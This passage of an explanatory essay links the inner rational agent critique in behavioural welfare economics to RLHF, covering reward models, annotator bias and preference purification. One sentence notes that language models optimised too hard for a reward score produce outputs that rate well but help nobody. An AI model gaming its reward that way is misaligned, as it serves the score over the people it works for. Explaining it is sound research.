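# The inner rational agent critique of correcting human mistakes in AI training data

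## How AI systems learn from human judgements, and what it means to correct them

The inner rational agent critique comes from behavioural welfare economics, which studies what makes people better off given that they often choose inconsistently. Many economists in that field treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argued that this method assumes a flawless chooser inside each person, and that its users have given no good reason to believe in one.

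The argument matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons, labels or choices. People who give this feedback contradict themselves and each other. A developer can use the feedback as given or try to correct the answers that look like mistakes. Correcting them requires some idea of what the right answer would have been, which is the subject of the economists' dispute.

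### Training on comparisons

The best-known way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the model produces two outputs for the same prompt, such as two replies to a question about sleeping better, and a person called an annotator marks the better one. The developer uses many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number as a score. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

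Annotators never see most of the outputs that shape the finished system, because the reward model scores those outputs instead. It applies what it learned from the annotators' answers, including their mistakes, to text that no person has rated. Its score only approximates what people want, so a language model optimized too strongly for that score can produce outputs that rate well but are useful to nobody. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

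Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this approach to deep learning before anyone used it for chatbots. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, spending an average of three to five seconds on each pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not be compared. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip. They excluded the "cannot compare" answers, so the reward model was not trained on the only answers saying that the clips could not be ranked.

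RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. They use AI-generated judgements alongside human ones, though Lambert says the proportions are not publicly known for the latest models. Comparisons remain the usual tool for qualities such as tone and style, which are hard to define with rules.

### The score behind the choices

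To turn a pile of choices into scores, a developer needs a theory of how the scores give rise to the choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, here with a parameter for reliability added:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the annotator picks output A over output B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives one half when z is 0. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the annotator picks the output with the higher score.

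Suppose that A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. With β = 1, the formula gives logistic(1), or about 0.73, so the annotator picks A roughly 73 times in 100. The probability rises to about 0.95 with β = 3 and falls to about 0.55 with β = 0.2. At β = 0 the annotator is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking A approaches 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities.

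In training, the developer applies the formula in reverse, starting with the choices and looking for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators picked A, the best-fitting gap at β = 1 is very nearly 1. The 27 choices of B count as the noise expected around a gap of that size, not as evidence of a second opinion.

So the formula makes an assumption about people before any data come in. It gives each output one score for a given prompt, and that score does not change with the order of the two outputs on the screen or the reader's mood. Christiano and colleagues called the reward a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, state openly that people have a latent reward function, or that it is at least reasonable to model them as if they did. They add that developers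 typically fix β at a single value, which treats every departure from the scores as random error of the same general size.

The formula cannot represent some patterns of choice. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that it restricts RLHF to preferences that a single score can express and that are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C). Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. To match these choices, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible. If each pair is compared equally often, the formula fits best when all three outputs have the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair even though the annotators' choices follow a stable pattern.

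All this can be read more modestly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and the reward model as a proxy, without claiming to measure anything absolutely. Lambert also calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Christiano and colleagues compared their scores to Elo ratings in chess, which summarise past results and predict future ones. When a lower-rated player wins, nobody treats the result as a mistake and changes the record.

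The modest reading, on which the score only summarises what people chose, is a good basis for fitting a reward model but a poor one for correcting annotators. On this reading, a choice that departs from the score is unexpected, but there is not yet any reason to call it an error. To call it an error, one has to believe that the annotator was trying to report the score, or something behind it.

### Noise and mistakes

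The formula combines two kinds of theory. A normative model is a theory of how a rational person would choose. The usual example is expected utility theory, in which a rational person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. A descriptive model is a theory of how people actually choose. The best-known example is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It describes people as feeling a loss more keenly than an equal gain and misjudging very high and very low probabilities.

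The logistic rule describes how people choose by comparing them with a norm for how they should choose. The norm is a chooser who always takes the option with the higher score, and β measures how far real people fall short of it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people fall short in predictable directions rather than at random. People are swayed by the wording of a question, rely too much on the first number they hear and overweight losses.

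Random errors average out as the data grow, but systematic ones do not. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the longer of two equally good replies because they take length as a sign of effort, more data will only reinforce the reward model's bias towards longer replies. Allowing for carelessness does not correct this bias either. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a contractor answered at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent but does not change which choice is more likely.

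A developer who suspects a systematic mistake can do one of three things with the answer: discount it, replace it, or ask again.

Discounting keeps the answer but gives it less weight by lowering β for that comparison, as Horter and colleagues propose for answers that look biased. When two outputs have equal scores, an answer moves the scores apart in proportion to β, so halving β halves the effect. Deletion is the extreme case of discounting, where β = 0 and the answer has no effect. Infante and colleagues describe a version of deletion in economics, where B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested dropping choices that people made while their ability to take in or process information was impaired.

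Replacing a judgement goes further, because the developer substitutes the answer the person supposedly should have given. This requires a theory of the right answer as well as a suspicion that the person's answer was wrong. Infante and colleagues discuss such a proposal for medical decisions, in which a doctor would estimate how biases shaped a patient's survey answers and then compute what the patient would have said without them.

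Another option is to ask the person again, ideally after pointing out the inconsistency. The same medical proposal recommends this when an interview is possible. It is often the most respectful option, but someone still has to decide which questions to ask again, and treating the second answer as better is a further assumption.

### Purification and the agent inside

Infante and colleagues call the general project preference purification, a name they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist starts from a person's actual choices, uses a normative model to mark some of them as mistakes, and reconstructs the person's latent preferences, which are those the person would have acted on without the mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whose book *Nudge* made the approach famous, describe the mistakes as decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete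 information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The idea is appealing because it promises help without condescension, since the standard is supposed to be the person's own. For that promise to hold, the latent preferences must exist, and they must stay the same when the wording or the display changes. Otherwise the reconstructed preferences will still contain the inconsistency that the method is meant to remove.

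Infante and colleagues think purification divides a human being into an inner rational agent and a psychological shell. The agent reasons without error and has consistent preferences about everything that matters. The shell, made up of limited attention, faulty memory and weak will, distorts the agent's decisions before the person acts on them. Psychology explains the shell, but the theory assumes the agent's rationality without explaining it. Infante and colleagues find this especially odd in behavioural economists, because Kahneman had warned in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Their full case depends on whether even a person with no failings of reasoning would choose the same thing however the options were displayed.

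The inner rational agent critique is about economics and does not discuss reward models. But the logistic rule has a similar structure, with the reward r in place of the inner agent and the noise in place of the psychological shell. On the modest reading, this likeness is only formal, but it becomes substantial once a developer starts to overrule annotators by appealing to r.

### A coffee mug and an electricity bill

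An experiment with coffee mugs shows why it can be difficult to overrule people even when they are plainly inconsistent. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers were given a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. Choosers had no mug and said whether they would rather have a mug or the money at each price. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug with their own money at each price. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

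The sellers and the choosers could both go home with a mug or with the cash, on identical terms. The only difference between them was that the experimenters had told the sellers that the mug was already theirs. The two figures come from different students, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the sellers just happened to be fonder of mugs. A second run with 117 students at another university gave $7.00 for sellers and $3.50 for choosers.

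If offered $5 for the mug, the typical seller, who values it at $7.12, would keep it, while the typical chooser, who values it at $3.12, would take the money. Something seems to have gone wrong, since being told "this is yours" hardly seems a good reason to double one's valuation. One could say that sellers suffer from loss aversion and that the mug is really worth $3.12 to people. One could equally say that choosers undervalue the mug because they have not yet pictured it on their desks. Expected utility theory, applied to what people take home, requires the two valuations to agree, but a person could satisfy it by saying either $3.12 or $7.12 both times.

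None of the three remedies establishes a true value. Discounting the sellers' answers gives a figure near $3, while discounting the choosers' answers gives one near $7. Replacing the answers requires knowing the true value, which is what is in dispute. Asking again may not help either, since in related experiments by the same three researchers the gap between buyers and sellers held steady over four or five successive markets for the same good. A long conversation might bring some people to a single figure, but that would not show that the figure had been there all along.

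Energy tariffs are different, as Infante and colleagues grant. Several suppliers offer the same electricity at different prices, and we can safely assume that a customer would rather pay less for any given amount of it. In *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, Wilson and Waddams Price (2010) studied British customers who had changed supplier purely to save money. As a group, they secured less than half of the savings available to them, and at least 17 per cent ended up worse off than before. Those people made a mistake, and we can say so without a theory about their inner selves. The restriction to customers who cared only about price matters because someone who pays extra for a supplier's environmental record has made no error.

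The cases differ in the kind of ranking used to judge a choice a mistake. The ranking of tariffs is objective because it depends on the size of the bill, not on the customer's attitudes. A ranking of mugs against money, or of apples against chocolate bars, is subjective. It consists of the person's own judgements, and when those conflict, there is no independent fact to settle the matter.

Human feedback contains both kinds. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with the question of which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. An annotator who marks the wrong president as correct has made the same kind of mistake as the electricity customers. Preferring one goldfish poem before lunch and the other after it is more like what the students did with the mugs. Many comparisons mix the two, as when a charming reply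 contains a false date. Developers can often use a program to check the parts that have a right answer, so they tend to rely on human comparisons most where an objective ranking is hardest to find.

Anyone who proposes to correct the judgement of an annotator, a patient or a customer must say what standard makes it a mistake. A price is an adequate standard, and a recorded outcome may be too. A theory of rational choice, or a preference the person has never expressed, needs much more defence.

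## A cafeteria customer whose choice depends on the display

Sunstein and Thaler's standard example is a cafeteria. As Infante and colleagues retell it, customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently, and some of the food is healthier than the rest. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing what people eat. An opponent of paternalism would advise her to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler call that advice incoherent because, when the arrangement largely decides what people take, they have no independent choice for her to copy. They conclude that a well-meaning director should arrange the food in the way she thinks best for her customers.

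In *Nudge*, Sunstein and Thaler add that the aim is to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". This is hard to reconcile with the argument about the counter, because if customers have no settled preference between cake and fruit until the director lays out the food, it is unclear which of their judgements she should serve. Sunstein and Thaler answer that she should serve the customers' latent preference, which is what they would choose if they made no mistakes.

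The director could avoid the difficulty by saying that fruit is healthier and that health is what counts. She would then be acting like a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. Infante and colleagues point out that such a parent does not think the child is making a mistake, because the chocolate is pleasant and wanting it makes sense given every reason a two-year-old can understand. The parent overrules the child for its own good. Sunstein and Thaler do not want to treat adults that way, so their argument works only if choosing the cake is a mistake by the customer's own standard.

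### SuperReasoner at the counter

To test whether customers have any such standard, Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe and an improved version of him called SuperReasoner. Joe takes cream cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front, and each time he would pay a little extra to get the item in front. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but he also has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and every piece of published information. He lacks all the failings that Sunstein and Thaler blame for bad decisions, so his choices ought to reveal Joe's latent preferences. The argument then runs as follows:

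1. Latent preferences can guide the director only if they rank cake against fruit (completeness) and rank them the same way whatever the display (context-independence).
2. Joe's latent preferences are the ones that SuperReasoner's choices would reveal.
3. The things Joe cares about, such as health and enjoyment, may not settle whether cake or fruit is better overall.
4. If they do not settle it, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever item is in front.
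5. So SuperReasoner's choices may vary with the display just as Joe's do, and in that case Joe has no latent preference for the director to find.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that Joe's reasons may not be enough to settle his choice. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still needs a rate of exchange between health and pleasure. If some formula fixed that rate, he could do the calculation, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument in behavioural economics or rational choice theory that such a formula exists. He cannot look up the rate either, since it is supposed to be Joe's own and Joe may never have settled on one.

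A defender of purification might object that a cake's position on the counter is irrelevant, so no rational person could think the cake better because it stands in front. Infante and colleagues accept this if "preference" is used in Hausman's sense, in which to prefer cake is to judge it better after considering everything one takes to matter. Nobody can soundly judge cake better than fruit, and then fruit better than cake, because of a change that does not matter. But the definition does not guarantee that a person will reach any judgement. Hausman says that preferences must be complete if they are to determine every choice, but he does not claim that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner's choice can therefore change with the display without any change in his preferences. He may have no preference between cake and fruit, and take what is in front because he feels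 drawn to it and has no reason to resist.

Infante and colleagues also consider a looser view, on which even a preference that flips would be harmless. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that nothing in decision theory determines which options count as the same. If Joe thinks of "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options, his choices are consistent as he sees them. The completeness gap does not depend on this defence of Joe, which seems weaker because almost any inconsistency disappears if we describe the options finely enough.

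Being unable to rank two things is different from finding them equally good. The contractors who judged clips of robots had a separate answer for each. If Joe thought cake and fruit exactly equal, he would choose the fruit if it were slightly better. If he cannot rank them, he may still be undecided after that improvement. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a similar point about renting a flat. Suppose you are comparing a small flat near open country with flats of various sizes in a building far from the country but with a shorter commute. The largest flat in that building is clearly better than the small one near the country. Expected utility theory then requires an exact size at which flats in the building become the better choice, but many people's wishes about space, commuting and nature are not precise enough to determine one.

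Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person ought to make up his mind. One reason to think so is that people who keep changing their minds can lose money, for instance to an estate agent who charges a fee for every switch. Infante and colleagues find this type of argument less convincing, because someone who refuses every exchange is safe from the estate agent without having consistent preferences. But if SuperReasoner does make up his mind, he has to pick arbitrarily, because his reasons don't settle the choice. If he picks fruit, the director learns nothing about Joe, who has not picked. Thoma's "precision fallacy" is inferring that, because people ought to have precise preferences, we can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed any. This argument is the hardest part of the case to answer, because even if we grant the economists' whole theory of rationality,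 the director still does not know what to put at the front.

### Looking for the inner agent in psychology

Psychology might supply the reliable chooser that purification needs. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, fast and automatic, and System 2, slow and reflective. Sunstein and Thaler organise their review of the evidence around this division, and Infante and colleagues suspect that Sunstein and Thaler picture the inner agent as System 2 and the psychological shell as System 1. On that picture, Joe grabs the cake using System 1, and the director should find out what he would have chosen using System 2.

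Infante and colleagues reply that nobody is entitled to assume System 2 has a complete and consistent set of preferences. They also argue that System 2 may be unable to direct a person's life on its own, because it evolved to support System 1. System 1 is older, so it must once have produced reasonably successful behaviour without help, and Kahneman describes it as calling on System 2 when a problem proves difficult.

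The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best, because people's capacity for arithmetic also developed late and gives very consistent answers. But the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use System 2 as a standard, and slow, careful thought about cake and fruit may leave a person with no preference. Infante and colleagues allow that models with two systems may suit some people, such as a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They are more doubtful about economists extending the idea to everyday inconsistency. One model explains students' caution about small laboratory gambles with the assumption that the typical student has deliberately limited her access to cash to control her spending.

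The cafeteria also illustrates Kahneman's demand for a psychological explanation of rational choice. In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman's comments, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) note that attention explains choices that vary with the display. A prominent item gets more attention, and its good points then count for more when the person decides. This explains equally well why Joe takes the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday. Calling Monday's distribution of attention an error and Tuesday's correct adds nothing to the explanation, so any grounds for calling Monday's an error must come from outside the psychology.

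### Joe at the mirror

Hausman thinks they can come from what we know about Joe. According to Infante and colleagues, he agrees that no inner agent exists and denies that purification needs one. He describes a Joe who cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Surely, Hausman says, health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets. He says we can therefore conclude, without imagining a second person inside Joe, that Joe really prefers fruit.

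In their rejoinder, Infante and colleagues describe Joe differently. He cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too rigid about resolutions. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, hungry and with cake in view, he thinks that today is a day for spontaneity. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. He could therefore regret either choice, and the director would have to decide whether to believe Joe at the mirror or Joe in the cafeteria. She could ask him which setting shows his true self, but his answer might depend on where she asked him.

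The two sides are partly describing different men. Hausman's Joe regrets only the cake, while the Joe in the rejoinder would regret either choice. Both kinds of people surely exist, and we could try to tell them apart by asking them about the cake both at the counter and in front of the mirror, before and after they eat. Someone who condemns the cake every time and eats it anyway fits Hausman's description well. It is harder to know what to conclude about someone who condemns it only when they are full.

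Infante and colleagues would say that even the easy case assumes an inner rational agent. In their rejoinder, they explain that by "agent" they mean an assumed capacity to reach judgements that do not vary with context, by reasoning without error, and that they never thought economists believed in a literal person inside the person. On this definition, Hausman's Joe may well have an inner rational agent where cake is concerned, but that would be a finding about Joe and a particular choice, whereas purification assumes it is true of people in general.

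Hausman also suggests presenting the options "without bias" and recording what people choose. But two methods that both seem fair can give opposite answers. Psychologists have found pairs of options where people tend to pick one when choosing between them, but put a higher price on the other when valuing each separately. Neither method is obviously the biased one. Anyone deciding whether to collect comparisons or ratings from annotators could run into the same problem.

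### Attitudes that fit together

A defender of purification can also ask only whether people's attitudes fit together, not how they reason. Philosophers call this kind of fit structural rationality. It rules out combinations such as believing two contradictory things, or intending to reach a goal while refusing to take a step one believes is necessary. Joe's purified preferences are then the ones he would have if his attitudes fitted together and otherwise stayed as close as possible to what they are now. This definition doesn't require a flawless chooser inside him or any particular psychological process, so it answers the complaint that purification has no basis in psychology.

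Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he must choose the fruit to do so, knows the choice is up to him, and intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict. Replacing his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit would remove the conflict, so his purified preference seems to be for fruit.

Dropping the intention to stay healthy would also remove the clash. Each repair changes a single intention, so it is not clear that either leaves Joe closer to his actual self. One could choose between the repairs by appealing to the common knowledge that health is usually good for people, and by treating preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what welfare consists of. That is a sensible way to form an opinion about Joe's welfare, but general opinion about health then decides the matter, and "as judged by themselves" no longer describes the standard very well.

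The example also relies on Joe believing that one slice of cake is incompatible with staying healthy, which few people believe. Without that belief, his attitudes may already be consistent when he takes the cake, leaving nothing to correct. Structural rationality can therefore show that some people contradict themselves, but it does not fill the completeness gap, because a person with consistent attitudes can still have no view on whether cake is better than fruit.

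### Leaving some pairs unranked

The director might accept the gap. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a way to do this in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They separate the things a person can choose, such as cake and fruit, from the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the layout of the counter, which the director treats as irrelevant to welfare. After removing choices made with impaired attention, reasoning or self-control, the director counts x as better than y only if the person never chose y when x was available.

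Suppose the counter holds cake, fruit and a stale sandwich. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, depending on which is more prominent, and never takes the sandwich, even when it is the most prominent. Cake and fruit both rank above the sandwich, but neither ranks above the other. The director can conclude that the sandwich isn't worth promoting, but not whether to promote the cake or the fruit. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling some choice. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), Bernheim counts it as an advantage that the method respects choices directly and needs no untestable assumptions about the objectives behind them. A reward model cannot leave cake and fruit unranked, because it gives each a score, and two scores are either equal or one is higher.

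The word "never" makes this a strict condition, though. If Joe once picks up the sandwich while talking on the phone, the sandwich no longer ranks below the cake unless the director deletes that choice as inattentive. Real records contain many such slips, so the ranking depends heavily on which choices she deletes. The display makes that decision harder, because if a prominent cake distracts Joe from the fruit, prominent fruit presumably distracts him from the cake. If she deletes both choices, she has no evidence about which he prefers, and if she deletes only the choice of cake, she assumes he prefers the fruit, which is what she was trying to find out.

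Bernheim later proposed a narrower test, which Thoma explains and defends in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020). A choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them and would otherwise have chosen something else. If Joe takes the cake because he misread "contains nuts" as "contains no nuts", we can delete the choice if he would have left the cake had he read the label properly, but not if he would have taken it anyway. Merely taking the item in front is not a mistake on this test, since Joe knows what cake and fruit are.

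Sugden nevertheless groups Bernheim and Rangel with the other purifiers. Thoma takes Sugden's main challenge to be that if people's choices depend on context, we need a reason why only the choices that stay the same across contexts should count towards their welfare. Replying that these are the choices of an inner rational agent would assume the very idea Sugden disputes.

Thoma's answer starts from a dilemma about what latent preferences are. If they are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible as a general account of people like Joe. If they are only the preferences someone would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. Thoma imagines that if she already knew all public information, she would have no wish to read or learn, but this doesn't show whether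 reading is good for her as she is.

She avoids the dilemma by appealing to desires more basic than preferences, such as Joe's desires for health, for pleasure and to save money. People often work out an overall preference only when they have to choose. When Joe's choices vary with the display, each may be a permissible way of weighing desires that are too vague to fix a single answer. If he chooses the same food however it is displayed, his desires appear to be definite enough to settle the matter. Unvarying choices are therefore better evidence of his welfare than varying ones, and this conclusion doesn't require assuming that he reasoned badly when he took the cake.

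This seems a good reply to Sugden, and it makes Bernheim and Rangel's method much easier to defend than full purification. The method has a practical limit, since a choice can look consistent only because the conditions never changed. If the cafeteria had put cake at the front every day for ten years, Joe's record might show a firm preference for cake. The director could trust that ranking only if she had already moved the food around. Thoma also raises the moral worry that the method respects Joe's judgement about his ends but lets others overrule his judgement about the means. If we defer to people who may be wrong about what is good for them, it is not obvious why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it.

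Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) explains the logic of the field's main approaches, replies to Sugden's criticisms, and identifies limitations in Sugden's own proposal to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. On Thoma's reading of Bernheim and Rangel's method, Bernheim does not have to claim that Joe secretly prefers fruit, so the SuperReasoner example does not undermine his position. He does have to admit that the method will often give no answer in cases like Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria, where the choice depends on the display.

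### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, turn the dispute into what they call an impossibility result. They describe the field using four axioms, which in plain words come to roughly this:

- **Normative individualism:** the standard for a person's welfare comes from that person's own preferences.
- **Behavioural context-independence:** what the person actually chooses does not depend on context.
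- **Normative context-independence:** the preferences that define the person's welfare do not depend on context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** what the person chooses is what counts as better for them.

All four can hold together for someone whose choices never vary with the display, and traditional economics could rely on all of them. Joe's choices do vary with the display, which violates behavioural context-independence. If his choices still decide what is better for him, as consumer sovereignty requires, then cake is better when it is in front and fruit is better when it is in front. The standard for his welfare then varies with the display, which violates normative context-independence. To keep that standard fixed, the director has to give up consumer sovereignty and stop treating at least some of his choices as authoritative.

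*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies this as the main choice dividing the approaches in the field. Purifiers keep normative context-independence, the assumption that a person's welfare does not depend on context. But this assumption has limited justification when the person's behaviour does depend on context. An objective standard such as health could justify it, but normative individualism rules out such a standard as the basis for a person's welfare. Although the conclusion is called an impossibility result, it is only that there might be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from choices that may be incoherent.

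The director doesn't need a general strategy if she is worried about one customer. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) describes the inner rational agent critique as holding that true preferences are "at least sometimes" context-dependent, and the SuperReasoner example doesn't establish much more than that. Infante and colleagues suppose that Joe's reasons don't settle the matter, but another customer's reasons might easily settle it. Thoma likewise says that vague wishes are only one source of inconsistency, and that some choices misrepresent what a person wants.

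A customer may or may not have a latent preference that differs from his choice. One with a nut allergy who misreads the label prefers to avoid that cake wherever it stands on the counter, so the director helps him by pointing out the nuts. With a customer like Joe, she would have to find out whether he judges the cake the same way when he is hungry as when he is full. If she knows only that he took cake from one counter and fruit from another, she has no grounds for calling either choice a mistake.

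## A patient's survey answers corrected by expected utility theory

The cafeteria director can move the food and watch what Joe does next, but a doctor cannot run such a test on an unconscious patient. In an example from Infante and colleagues, the doctor has only the patient's answers to a survey, in which he made contradictory choices between hypothetical gambles over states of health. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, designed the medical proposal mentioned earlier for cases like this, where nobody can ask the patient again. The doctor removes the estimated effect of known biases from his answers and bases her decision on the corrected answers.

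Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's method, this one gives every option a number, as a reward model does. A developer would follow the same steps by estimating annotators' biases together with their scores and then training on the scores alone.

### Two questions about the same illness

Health economists often measure quality of life on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In one kind of survey question, called probability equivalence, the patient compares living with an illness for certain to having a treatment that brings full health if it works and death if it fails. The patient then says what chance of success would make the two equally attractive. If the answer is 75 per cent, then under expected utility theory, the illness has a utility of 0.75. Another kind, called certainty equivalence, fixes the treatment's chance of success and asks which state of health, if certain, would be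 just as good as the treatment.

Under expected utility theory, both questions must give the same utility for the same illness, but the first usually gives a higher one. Bleichrodt et al. (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite a study in which the utility of a single health state varied between 0.48 and 0.80. A treatment with a 65 per cent chance of success looks well worth trying if the utility is 0.48, but far too risky if it is 0.80.

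Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion. In the first question the patient starts from the illness, so full health looks like a gain and death like a loss. In the second he has no certain state to start from, and everything better than death looks like a gain. Suppose the illness has a utility of 0.6 and losses count double. Leaving probability weighting aside, the patient answering the first question weighs a possible gain of 0.4 against a possible loss of 0.6, which counts as 1.2. If p is the chance of full health, the two balance when p × 0.4 = (1 − p) × 1.2, so he says 75 per cent. In the second question nothing counts double, and his answers imply a utility of 0.6.

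The correction, as Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, sets it out, has four steps:

1. Fit a version of prospect theory to the patient's answers. It contains a utility for each outcome, a number for loss aversion, and two numbers for how the patient distorts the probabilities of gains and of losses.
2. Keep the fitted utilities.
3. Set the other three numbers to 1, which turns the model into expected utility theory.
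4. Choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

In the example, the third step lowers the 75 per cent to 60. If the available treatment works 70 per cent of the time, the patient would refuse it according to his literal answer but accept it according to his corrected one.

Bleichrodt and colleagues took the sizes of the distortions from existing research on prospect theory, and in their experiment the correction removed the gap between answers to the two kinds of question. That is good evidence for prospect theory as a descriptive model. It is weaker evidence of what the patient wants, because one could also close the gap in the other direction, by working out what he would have said to the second question if losses had counted double there too. Both answers would then be 0.75.

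In an example from Sugden, you win a competition and can take either €100 or a 50% chance of €250. You can see both sums as gains. Or you can think of yourself as already €100 richer and ask whether to risk it for another €150, which makes the gamble look worse. Sugden thinks it is a category mistake to ask which view is correct. He argues that expected utility theory can't be used to settle the question either, because it requires only consistency, as with the two valuations of the mug.

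### Savage's gambles

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised and the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. Infante and colleagues use it to examine the correction. It has four gambles:

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

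In Situation 1 a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and in Situation 2 between Gambles 3 and 4. Many people take Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4. They want the certain half million, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they choose the gamble with the bigger prize.

This combination violates expected utility theory. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of U. Gamble 1 is then worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.89 + 0.1U, so Gamble 1 is better if U is below 1.1. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1U, so Gamble 3 is also better if U is below 1.1. A consistent person therefore takes either both safer gambles (1 and 3) or both riskier ones (2 and 4).

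Prospect theory allows the forbidden pattern because it replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's standard formula for gains is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

It gives w(0.10) = 0.186, w(0.11) = 0.195, w(0.99) = 0.912 and w(1) = 1. Raising the chance from 99 per cent to certainty therefore adds 0.088 to the weight, about ten times the 0.009 added by raising it from 10 to 11 per cent.

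The later, "cumulative" version of the theory applies the weights to the chance of winning at least a given sum. In this version, Gamble 2 is worth 0.186U + (0.912 − 0.186), which is less than 1 when U is below about 1.47. Gamble 4 is worth 0.186U, which exceeds Gamble 3's 0.195 when U is above about 1.05. Anyone whose U is between about 1.05 and 1.47 therefore gives the forbidden pair of answers. All the prizes are gains, so loss aversion plays no part.

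Two patients who both choose Gambles 1 and 4 can have different answers changed if the fitted model gives a U of 1.08 for one and 1.12 for the other. The correction discards the decision weights and applies expected utility theory, under which both choices depend only on whether U is below 1.1. It therefore changes the first patient's Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and the second patient's Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

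U is an estimate, and these two answers establish only that it lies between 1.05 and 1.47. A defender can fairly say that the patients differ in U and that the rest of the survey would show it, but the first patient's estimate could easily have been 1.12 if a few other answers had been different. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the weighting function, which the analyst chose to get a good fit, so that choice helps determine which of the patient's answers counts as the error.

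### Knowing the odds and still choosing Gamble 1

Calling the decision weights a bias suggests that the patient got something wrong, and Infante and colleagues ask what it was. The survey tells him every probability, so if we asked him how likely a 1 per cent outcome was, he would say 1 per cent. He would have made an error if he had tried to calculate expected utilities and used the wrong probabilities, but hardly anybody chooses between gambles that way. He behaves *as if* he held false beliefs only when his choices are compared with a calculation he never attempted.

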